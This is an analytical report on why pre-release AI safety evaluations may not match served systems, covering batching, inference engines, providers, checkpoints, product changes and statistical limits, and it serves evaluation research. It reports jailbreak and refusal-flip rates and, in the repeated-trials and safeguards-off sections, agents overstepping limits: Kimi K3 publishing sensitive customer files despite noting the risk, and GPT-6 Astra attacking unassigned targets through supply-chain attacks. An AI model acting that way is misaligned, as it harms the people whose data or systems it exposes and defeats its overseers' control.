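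They know this because they placed a program between the harnesses and the models to record every request, which few testers do. The record shows when a harness leaves a setting out, but not what a commercial server then does. A provider could change its default, or a router could send the request to a provider with a different one, without anything changing on the tester's side. Larsen also left out a setting in his study. His requests to the judge set no temperature, so Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the answers at the API's default of 1.0, which probably made its labels more inconsistent.

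### Requests processed together

Users can't choose which other requests share their batch, and the batch affects rounding. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether this changes refusals. The protocol runs the same prompt at temperature 0, both alone and in batches of up to 32, and compares the labels. It does the same with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to check whether refusals change more often than other answers.

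With three models of 1 to 3 billion weights, labels changed on 0.51 per cent of the safety prompts and 0.14 per cent of the ordinary questions. One person read 63 of the changed answers and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. Most of the other label changes came from the automatic scoring, for example when a refusal was worded differently. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate for safety prompts at about 0.16 per cent, close to the rate for ordinary questions, so these results show little sign of a weakness specific to safety.

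Kadadekar then extended the comparison to 15 models, and the gap between safety prompts and ordinary questions disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as labels on ordinary questions. Some models never flipped, and one flipped on 2.39 per cent of prompts. The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, but fragility correlated strongly (0.91) with how often a model's text changed at all under batching. An operator can therefore screen for fragile models without harmful prompts, by checking how often ordinary answers change.

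The direction of the changes was inconsistent. Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so batching made the models slightly more cautious overall. A separate test varied the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect, but 28 of the 31 changes went in the unsafe direction. That test could have missed an overall effect smaller than 4.7 points. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1 per cent of cases that requests had shared a batch, which weakens the null result.

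Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed earlier, using the same type of chip. With standard vLLM, 22 labels changed, but with repeatable kernels of the kind Thinking Machines Lab built, no labels or text changed. For these small models at temperature 0, an operator can remove the problem by using the slower, repeatable kernels.

At a rate of 0.16 per cent, about 160 of every 100,000 harmful requests a service receives would get a different verdict depending on the load, in one direction or the other. The rate is far below Larsen's 7.8 per cent at temperature 0, although rounding is the main physical cause in both studies. The two studies counted flips differently, so a flip rate needs to be quoted with its counting method. Larsen looked for any difference among five answers, used three labels and relied on a judge that was itself random, whereas Kadadekar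 compared answers in pairs and corrected the scores by hand.

### Engines and providers

Refusals differed more between engines than they did with batching. Pape and colleagues ran their reference library and five engines on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with 12 seeds each. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the share of successful jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. This model had also lost the most accuracy from Ollama's defaults, but the reason for the safety gap is unknown because the researchers looked for causes only on maths and science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was low on every engine, at 2.0 per cent on vLLM.

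The DeepSeek model complied about half the time, 51.8 per cent on vLLM. When a model is nearly as likely to comply as to refuse on many requests, changing the engine can change many of the outcomes. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, so the 8.9-point gap between engines is about nine requests. Chance alone would often produce a gap of about that size between two separate samples of 100 requests, but all the engines received the same requests, so the gap probably reflects different behaviour on those prompts. It is less certain whether the gap would recur on a new set.

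In the blog post *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports differences that sometimes reach 10 points or more on security tests of gpt-oss-20b between a consumer graphics card running the transformers library and a data-centre chip running vLLM. The chip and the software changed together, and the post gives few details, so it is only weak support for the same conclusion.

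There is less evidence about commercial services. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis sent identical questions to many providers of the same open-weight model, but measured capability, not refusals. The available safety evidence compares different companies' models, or different ways of accessing one model.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests models from several companies on biological research requests at different levels of risk. After adjusting for task type and risk level, using Anthropic's API predicted a refusal much more strongly than using any other provider's. Almost all of those refusals carried the same policy code and used a small set of standard texts, which fits a common mechanism better than a model reasoning about each request. The paper therefore attributes the result to the whole access path rather than to the weights. Because each company mostly serves its own models, these data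 can't separate the two.

The same route can also lead to a different model. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, recorded which model answered each request to Claude Fable 5 and found that a fallback model answered 29.9 per cent of them. A fallback model answered at least one request in 27.6 per cent of the 801 trials, compared with the 20.9 per cent the vendor had reported for the same benchmark. Organizations that enrol for verified security work get a more permissive route, so a test by one of them would measure a different service from the one other customers use, even with the same model name. A refusal count would also miss the rerouted requests, because the user still gets an answer.

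### Long contexts

Most refusal tests use short prompts. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, took the easiest version of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and added up to 200,000 tokens of other text before or after the task. With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved differently:

| Model | Refusals as the context grew | Ability to complete tasks |
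|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Harmless tasks fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Too few long harmless runs to say |

The paper's abstract reports that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10 per cent at 200,000 tokens, but its results section reports a fall by half. Either way, the model could no longer complete even harmless tasks at that length, so refusing less often didn't lead to much harm. DeepSeek V3.1 is more worrying, although its change was small. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often, could still do the work, and scored higher on the harmful tasks.

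Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals in very long contexts, so a rising refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. They also found that agents sometimes refused only after they had started using tools. They accessed GPT-4.1 nano through OpenAI and the other three models through OpenRouter, so a provider's own filters may have influenced the results. Random tokens are also unlike anything a user would send. Text placed before the task is closer to a long conversation, and performance degraded more slowly in that case. But the extra text was not a conversation in which a user gradually pushed the model towards a harmful answer, so the results provide little evidence about that situation.

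### Chance or a systematic difference

A single test gives about the same result for a model that always fails on the same 5 per cent of requests and a model that has a 5 per cent chance of failing on any request. After ten attempts at each request, the first model has still failed on 5 per cent of them, while the second has failed at least once on about 40 per cent. Repeated runs can distinguish the two, and Feng and colleagues ran every task four times. The table covers only tasks for which the agent completed an equivalent harmless task in all four runs. The last column gives the share of these tasks that would have shown harm at least once if all of a model's tasks had been equally risky.

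| Model, across its harnesses | Harm in an average run | Harm in at least one of four runs | Harm in all four runs | At least one, if all tasks were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.6% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 25.4% | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.6% | 39.0% | 18.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.0% | 59.6% | 43.6% | 94.7% |

The failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Even so, a test with a single run would have missed a third of the tasks on which Qwen3.8-Max could cause harm. In Howard and colleagues' temperature results, lost refusals were also concentrated in particular prompts. If every refused prompt had had the same 8.1 per cent chance of losing its refusal in each sample, 57 per cent would have lost it at least once in ten samples, well above the 14.5 to 38.2 per cent they observed for coherent answers.

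The average refusal rate is much steadier than the individual outcomes. Across the four repetitions, each model's average had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.2 points. A single run per task is therefore enough to estimate the average refusal rate in one configuration, but not to decide whether a particular request is safe or to estimate what a persistent user will eventually get.

In one of Feng and colleagues' tasks, an agent must make customer files downloadable without a login. Running in Codex, Kimi K3 noted in its reasoning that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. It then decided that Codex's instruction to work autonomously ruled that out, and published the files. In another run with the same harness, it interpreted the instruction differently and stopped. Repeating the test reveals this kind of variation.

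Repeating tasks in one harness does not reveal the harness's effect. GLM-5.3 caused harm at least once on 28.4 per cent of tasks with Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0 per cent with Codex. Codex's instructions, unlike Mini-SWE-agent's, tell the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. This may not explain the whole gap, because the two harnesses also sent different sampling settings. A tester who used only Mini-SWE-agent could have repeated the tasks many more times without approaching 77 per cent.

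## When a developer tests one version and releases another

A company that serves its own closed model controls both the test and the service, so it should find it easier than anyone else to keep the two alike. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have had to explain several mismatches. Sometimes the company kept training the model after the tests. In other cases the weights stayed the same, but a product setting changed, requests went to the wrong servers, or the company had turned off its safeguards for the test.

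### The o1 system card

When large developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI (2024) released o1, a reasoning model, and its system card on 5 December 2024. Some of the tests determined whether OpenAI could release o1, because the company's Preparedness Framework allowed it to release only models that it rated medium risk or lower after safety measures. The framework covered four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously.

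Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on several tests. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the model has to find hidden text. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, o1 solved 46 per cent of the high-school puzzles, 13 per cent of the college ones and 13 per cent of the professional ones, compared with 50, 25 and 16 per cent for o1-preview.

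An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. The card disclosed this only in a sentence on page 15 that called the tested model "near-final".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that OpenAI had published a weaker model's results under o1's name. He had written a draft about the card before he learned this. As far as he could tell, the tests meant to establish that o1 was safe to release had not been run on o1, or on the more powerful o1 pro that OpenAI launched with it. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

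Roon's defence was that OpenAI now had to write these cards very often, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous rather than to show off what it can do. The second point weakens his defence, because the version the testers used matters more if the purpose is to certify a particular model.

On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the online card that named two checkpoints and listed which tests had run on each.

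| Tests | Version of o1 |
|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias | o1-dec5-release |
| Safety of the model's written reasoning; performance in other languages | o1-dec5-release |
| Red teaming (attempts by outside experts to make the model misbehave) | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Preparedness tests | o1-near-final-checkpoint |

According to a footnote, the card did not cover an improved o1 that OpenAI had launched on 17 December. OpenAI had therefore already replaced the newer of the two versions by the time readers learned what it had tested.

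The list shows that Mowshowitz was wrong on two points. He assumed that the refusal and jailbreak tests had also used the old checkpoint, and hoped that the "real o1" had improved on a jailbreak score that disappointed him, but that score came from the release version. He also presumed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, had worked with the final model, but according to the card, METR had "an earlier checkpoint". He was right that the preparedness tests, which governed the release, had used the old checkpoint.

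OpenAI argued that both checkpoints came from the same base model and that the later training had brought only small improvements in following instructions and output formats, so it "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable". This reasoning is plausible for what the model knows, since a few weeks of training on formatting are unlikely to teach it much about pathogens.

The argument is weaker for hacking and other work with tools, because the late training improved instruction following, which had held the tested checkpoint back. According to OpenAI's own card, o1 trailed o1-preview at capture-the-flag largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. METR thought that around 70 per cent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. The released model follows instructions and formats better, so it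 would presumably avoid some of those failures, and the published scores probably understate what it could do.

This probably didn't affect the cybersecurity rating. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview low, so o1 could have scored as high as o1-preview and still been rated low. This is less certain for autonomy, where METR found that small changes to the scaffold raised the score a lot. The added section reports no test that OpenAI ran on both checkpoints, and even one would have shown how much the scores changed.

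Mowshowitz also objected to the direction of the error. OpenAI describes its preparedness results as a lower bound on risk, since better prompts or scaffolds might draw out more capability. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint makes the lower bound even lower and doesn't help establish an upper one.

### Checkpoints after o1

OpenAI's later *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, avoided some of the confusion by listing which checkpoint each test used. Red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and every other test used the launched model. OpenAI again judged that the earlier results still held, but this time only the few tests that take people the longest to repeat depended on that judgement.

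Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* summarizes a Financial Times report, published by 11 April 2025, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of the same report, cites a former technical employee who called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then develops further. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

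"Nearly identical" describes the models' training, and the models may still behave differently. In Kaya's experiments on quantization, described earlier, errors half the size of ordinary four-bit rounding changed how often a small model complied with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. Further training differs from rounding, and OpenAI's models are far larger, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI's checkpoints differed in safety. But a small change to the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in refusals, and a developer can easily check by rerunning a sample of the tests.

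In a rare published comparison, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The earlier checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one finished 6 of 10.

The success rate doubled, but there were too few runs to rule out chance. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the newer checkpoint would get at least six of them about 18 per cent of the time. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need roughly 40 runs on each checkpoint for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Long agent tasks are expensive, so evaluators seldom run that many. A developer who says that a late change made no difference may therefore have been unable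 to detect one.

Some developers now test several checkpoints during training. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's system card for that model, which was released in February 2026. To check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts of those tests from a mixture of models, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Tests on several snapshots can reveal a trend, and if the final model is among them, the developer doesn't have to argue that earlier results apply to it. How much this helps outside readers depends on whether the system card reports each snapshot's results separately.

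Other cards don't identify the version tested. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose after release, examines the card for OpenAI's GPT-5. The card names the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but OpenAI's API offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't say which of them produced the safety scores. It is less specific on this point than the corrected o1 card, and an auditor who wanted to repeat the tests wouldn't know which version to request. The paper adds that OpenAI's terms of use restrict benchmarking by competitors.

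A system card can also leave the tested configuration unclear even when it covers the released checkpoint. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote in its announcement that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Different scores may therefore come from different reasoning effort settings. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

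Taking the highest score across effort settings makes sense for a dangerous capability, where the aim is to find out what the model can do at its best. But it overestimates what a customer will get, even one who chooses the highest effort, because the best score may come from another setting. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came at high effort, not maximum. Chance also inflates the highest score. If five effort settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest of the five would be about 1.2 points too high on average.

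### Three changes to Claude Code

Companies can also alter what users get after a release without changing the model's weights. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the last also affected Opus 4.7.

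| Change | In effect | Reason for it | What Anthropic's tests showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits that made the program seem frozen | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Older reasoning deleted after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster return to old sessions | No fault |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.7 wrote too much | No loss |

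Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so an outside evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have got normal scores while Claude Code's customers were getting worse answers from the same model.

Anthropic's tests did show that lower effort gave slightly worse results. The company accepted this so that customers would wait less and use up their allowance more slowly. Customers could raise the effort again, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision after more complaints. Since then, the default has been high effort for most models and a still higher setting for Opus 4.7.

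The second change had a bug. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation history, which gives it a record on later turns of why it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic also stores recently processed conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's pause the stored copy is gone, and the system has to process the whole conversation again. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once at that point, to shorten the request, and then go back to keeping everything. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude Code deleted the reasoning behind the current step too.

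The model could still see its past actions but fewer and fewer of the reasons for them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. This resembles the ARC-AGI-3 case, in which OpenAI's model scored much higher once the harness kept its reasoning and summarized long histories. The deletions also changed the text the cache relied on, so requests cost more. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowance sooner.

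The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and benchmark tasks normally run without long pauses. Two other changes made it harder to find. Anthropic's staff were using a version that included an experiment with how the server queued messages, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

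The length limit restricted the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it had chosen. After the complaints, its engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent lower with the limit, and Anthropic withdrew it immediately. The account doesn't give the number of tasks in that evaluation or how many others showed no drop, so chance may explain part of the 3 per cent, though the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

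The three failures had different causes. Anthropic measured the effect of lower effort but misjudged how much customers would mind. It didn't test the situation in which the reasoning bug occurred. It tested the length limit, but with too narrow a set of evaluations.

The company's list of causes may also be incomplete. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. It found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code, and dated the shift from late February to early March, but the effort setting changed only on 4 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of its data because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning. He added that in early February Opus 4.6 had started to adjust how much it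 reasoned on each task, which might explain some of the findings.

Nolan also quotes a complaint from a research manager at Microsoft, who found the program sloppy even with the effort set to maximum. The lower default can't explain that, but the reasoning bug could, if he often came back to old sessions. Anthropic also had trouble tracing the reports it received to a cause, because the three changes reached different customers on different dates and together looked like a vague general decline.

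### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025, some of Anthropic's customers got worse answers although nobody had meant to change the product. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, sells it through its own API, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, and holds all of these to what it calls strict equivalence standards. It was also preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. From 5 August, ordinary short requests began reaching those servers by mistake and got worse answers.

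At first the mistake affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more short requests to the wrong kind of server, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the mistake affected 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, so customers who paid for the same model had very different chances of a bad answer depending on the platform they used.

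The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered a request was likely to get the follow-up messages too. If users had each sent 20 messages in the worst hour and Anthropic had chosen a server afresh for every message, about 97 per cent of them would have got at least one answer from a wrong server, and about three on average. With perfectly sticky routing, 16 per cent would have got all 20 answers from a wrong server and the rest none. The overall share of answers from wrong servers is the same in both cases, but Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and a user whose whole session went to a wrong server had no good answers in between.

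A benchmark would easily miss this. Suppose Anthropic had run 500 questions on its public service during the worst hour, and that the wrong servers answered 70 per cent correctly and the right ones 80 per cent. About 80 questions would have gone to the wrong servers, and the score would have fallen from 80 to 78.4 per cent. The standard error on 500 questions is about 1.8 points, so the drop would have looked like noise. In the first weeks of August, the drop would have been less than a tenth of a point. These accuracy figures are invented, since the postmortem doesn't include a measure of how much worse the misrouted answers were.

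Anthropic gives similar reasons. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't pick up what users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Two other faults overlapped with the routing error. A misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token. Because the symptoms differed across platforms, nobody connected the rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

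In 2025 and again in 2026, customers suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving computing power. The company denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the routing error is consistent with that denial, since the affected requests went to servers built for longer contexts, an unlikely way to save money. The lower effort setting in Claude Code did reduce the computing power used for each task, whatever the reason for it.

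### Tests with the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a different system from the one users are served. If a classifier blocks every question about explosives, a test through the ordinary service shows what the classifier does but very little about the model behind it. To learn how the model itself would behave, evaluators ask the developer to relax or switch off the safeguards.

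In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through the public developer API, and OpenAI relaxed some of its filters for the tests. They write that they were studying the models, not products built on them, and that many of the findings won't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters.

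In the test, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote the system prompts, played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. When the system prompt encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bombs and attacks on sporting events, often after one direct request. Bowman and colleagues point out that safeguards they didn't test may block much of this in practice. They also warn against reading anything into the absolute scores, which depend heavily on the scenarios they chose. Differences between models are more informative.

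In the other half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. Some external safeguards were again relaxed, which OpenAI called common practice for tests of dangerous capabilities. It cautioned that the results came from deliberately difficult situations and don't directly represent real-world misbehaviour.

Settings other than the safeguards also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI left Claude's reasoning on in most tests, while Bowman and colleagues tested the same two Claude models with reasoning off. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models were more resistant without reasoning. In its hallucination tests, which didn't let the models search the web, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. A customer who uses Claude with a search tool would probably see fewer of those refusals.

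A compliance rate measured with the filters off describes the model without its filters. Suppose a model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests, and the product's filters stop 90 per cent of the resulting answers. Users would then get four harmful answers. The joint exercise could estimate the model's compliance rate but not the share of answers the filters stop, and ChatGPT's users and API customers may have different filters. The unfiltered rate still matters because someone may find a way around the filters, or the developer may relax them for a particular customer.

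Testing a model without safety training goes a step further, because its weights differ from those of the released model. For its preparedness tests of o1, OpenAI also used research versions that had not received the launched model's additional safety training and were never intended for release. It wanted something close to the worst case, and as a precaution it gave the launched model the same risk ratings as these versions. This deliberate mismatch is easier to defend than the accidental one in the same card. A model without safety training should be more willing to do harm than the released one, so testing it is unlikely to make the released one look safer than it is.

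AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra differed from the public service in two ways. TNW reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute used a pre-release version and that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, all in a simulated environment, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. It used supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

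It is unclear how much the classifiers would have lowered the 29.2 per cent. A classifier that screens users' requests would have had nothing to block, because the harmful idea came from the model. One that also screens the model's commands might have stopped the attack partway through. To find out, AISI or OpenAI would have to run the same scenarios on the released version with its classifiers on.

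## What a safety test before release shows about the served system

Developers publish safety results so that people can judge a product, but a test describes only the configuration in which somebody ran it. Suppose a model answers 1 per cent of the harmful requests in a test before release and refuses the rest. Customers can rely on that figure only if three premises hold:

1. The tested configuration had the property in question, S. Here S is a failure rate of at most 1 per cent.
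2. Every served configuration matches the tested one on S to within an agreed margin.
3. The mix of served configurations hasn't changed since somebody checked the match. The mix means both which configurations exist and how much traffic each one gets.

If all three are true, users get a system with S, give or take the margin. In symbols, let f(C) be the failure rate of configuration C, s the limit in the first premise and m the margin. If served configuration C_i handles a share w_i of the harmful requests, the overall failure rate is

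F = Σ_i w_i f(C_i) ≤ s + m

If s is 1 per cent and m is 2 percentage points, F can be as high as 3 per cent, three times the figure from the test.

If each served configuration matches the tested one, traffic can shift among them without breaking this limit, and only a new or altered configuration can break it. If the developer has shown a match only for the average of current traffic, a change in each configuration's share of traffic can break it too.

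Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write out arguments of this kind, with evidence for every step, and call them safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI. Its guidelines concern training runs, while the argument here is about what happens after training.

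### What evidence developers supply

| Premise | Evidence it needs | How often the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested configuration had S | Enough trials, a reliable judge, a record of the settings and the requests | Usually, though often with gaps in the settings |
| Served configurations match it on S | The same safety test on each one, with a margin chosen beforehand | Seldom; more often the developer's judgement that results carry over |
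| The mix hasn't changed | A log of changes and traffic shares, and new tests after changes | Almost never |

Even the first premise needs qualifying, because a system's failure rate depends on the requests it receives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two figures for harassment. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed text 17.8 per cent of the time on difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. About 0.056 per cent of them potentially broke the harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, so a claim about S has to specify the requests it covers.

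This method also let OpenAI directly check the second premise. When it had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite its own replies, the rates differed from those in production, although the model and the conversations were the same. OpenAI says the errors are sometimes significant and notes that the contexts and environments of real use are hard to reconstruct. It adds that in earlier research the method could still predict whether a model's true rates would rise very sharply. The estimate is therefore useful for warning of sharp increases, but poor for showing that two configurations match within a narrow margin.

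OpenAI relies on judgement for other configurations. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel on each request. OpenAI treats most of GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. This is reasonable, but it can miss differences that the developer doesn't expect to matter. One product name can also cover several models. The GPT-5 system card lists six versions, focuses on two and puts results for the others in an appendix.

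The third premise depends on what prompts a new test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the triggers include a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features. A change to load balancing or a new engine version would probably not trigger one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, so these triggers may change.

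In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models, and OpenAI warns that these scores may differ slightly from those at launch. Readers could compare cards to look for changes over time, though some of the difference would be ordinary test noise.

Outside evaluators with enough access could check all three premises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and staff. Their first assignments are to look for covert misbehaviour, analyse models during training, assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and find gaps in the company's alignment tests. These assignments do not include comparing the configurations that customers use.

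### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose testers send 300 different harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate need not be zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A test with no failures in 300 trials shows, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, the testers would still see no failures in 300 trials 22 per cent of the time. A service that gets 100,000 harmful requests a day would answer 500 of them at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 at 1 per cent.

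This calculation assumes that the 300 requests are a fair sample of what users ask and that each trial adds new information. Suppose the testers instead send 30 requests ten times each, and the model either always or never fails on a given request. They then have only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent. Real models fall between this case and full independence, but Feng and colleagues found that failures concentrate in particular tasks.

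A perfect result on a small sample is also weak evidence that a safety tool works. Kadadekar's screen for quantized files flagged all ten files that had lost refusals, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate extends down to 72 per cent.

All 300 trials also used the same configuration. If that configuration handles only part of the traffic, the 1 per cent limit applies only to that part.

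### A worse path for a tenth of the traffic

Suppose 90 per cent of harmful requests reach a configuration that fails 1 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent reach one that fails 20 per cent of the time, perhaps a badly converted four-bit copy. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%

A developer who tested only the main configuration would correctly report a failure rate of 1 per cent, while the service as a whole failed 2.9 per cent of the time. Running more trials on the main configuration would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to 2.9 per cent, because those trials would miss the smaller path, which causes 69 per cent of the failures.

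Sampling from real traffic works much better. Of 300 harmful requests picked at random, about 30 would take the bad path, and the testers would expect nearly nine failures in all. The chance of seeing none would be about one in 7,000.

The overall failure rate can also rise when no configuration has changed. When Anthropic misrouted requests in August 2025, the affected share of Sonnet 4 traffic rose from 0.8 per cent to a peak of 16 per cent. With the invented failure rates above, that increase would raise the overall rate from about 1.2 to 4.0 per cent.

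The average failure rate matters most for harm that users run into by accident. Someone who wants harmful answers can look for the weakest path, and with an open-weight model can choose the provider. If attempts are independent, at least one of ten would succeed 89 per cent of the time on the bad path and 10 per cent of the time on the main one. For deliberate misuse, a developer needs to know the failure rate of the worst path that an attacker can reach.

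### "The model cannot do this"

A finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability applies to served configurations that differ from the tested one, as long as none of them draws out more ability than the test did. Evaluators therefore deliberately test the strongest setup they can build, even if hardly any customer uses it. If the model fails at a task with every advantage, it should also fail with a shorter output limit, less reasoning or a worse scaffold. A single strong test can then cover many configurations, including some that don't exist yet. A test at ordinary settings would be closer to what most customers get, but would reveal less about what a determined attacker could achieve.

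Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If the company plans to release the weights, evaluators should also try fine-tuning the model, since an attacker could do that.

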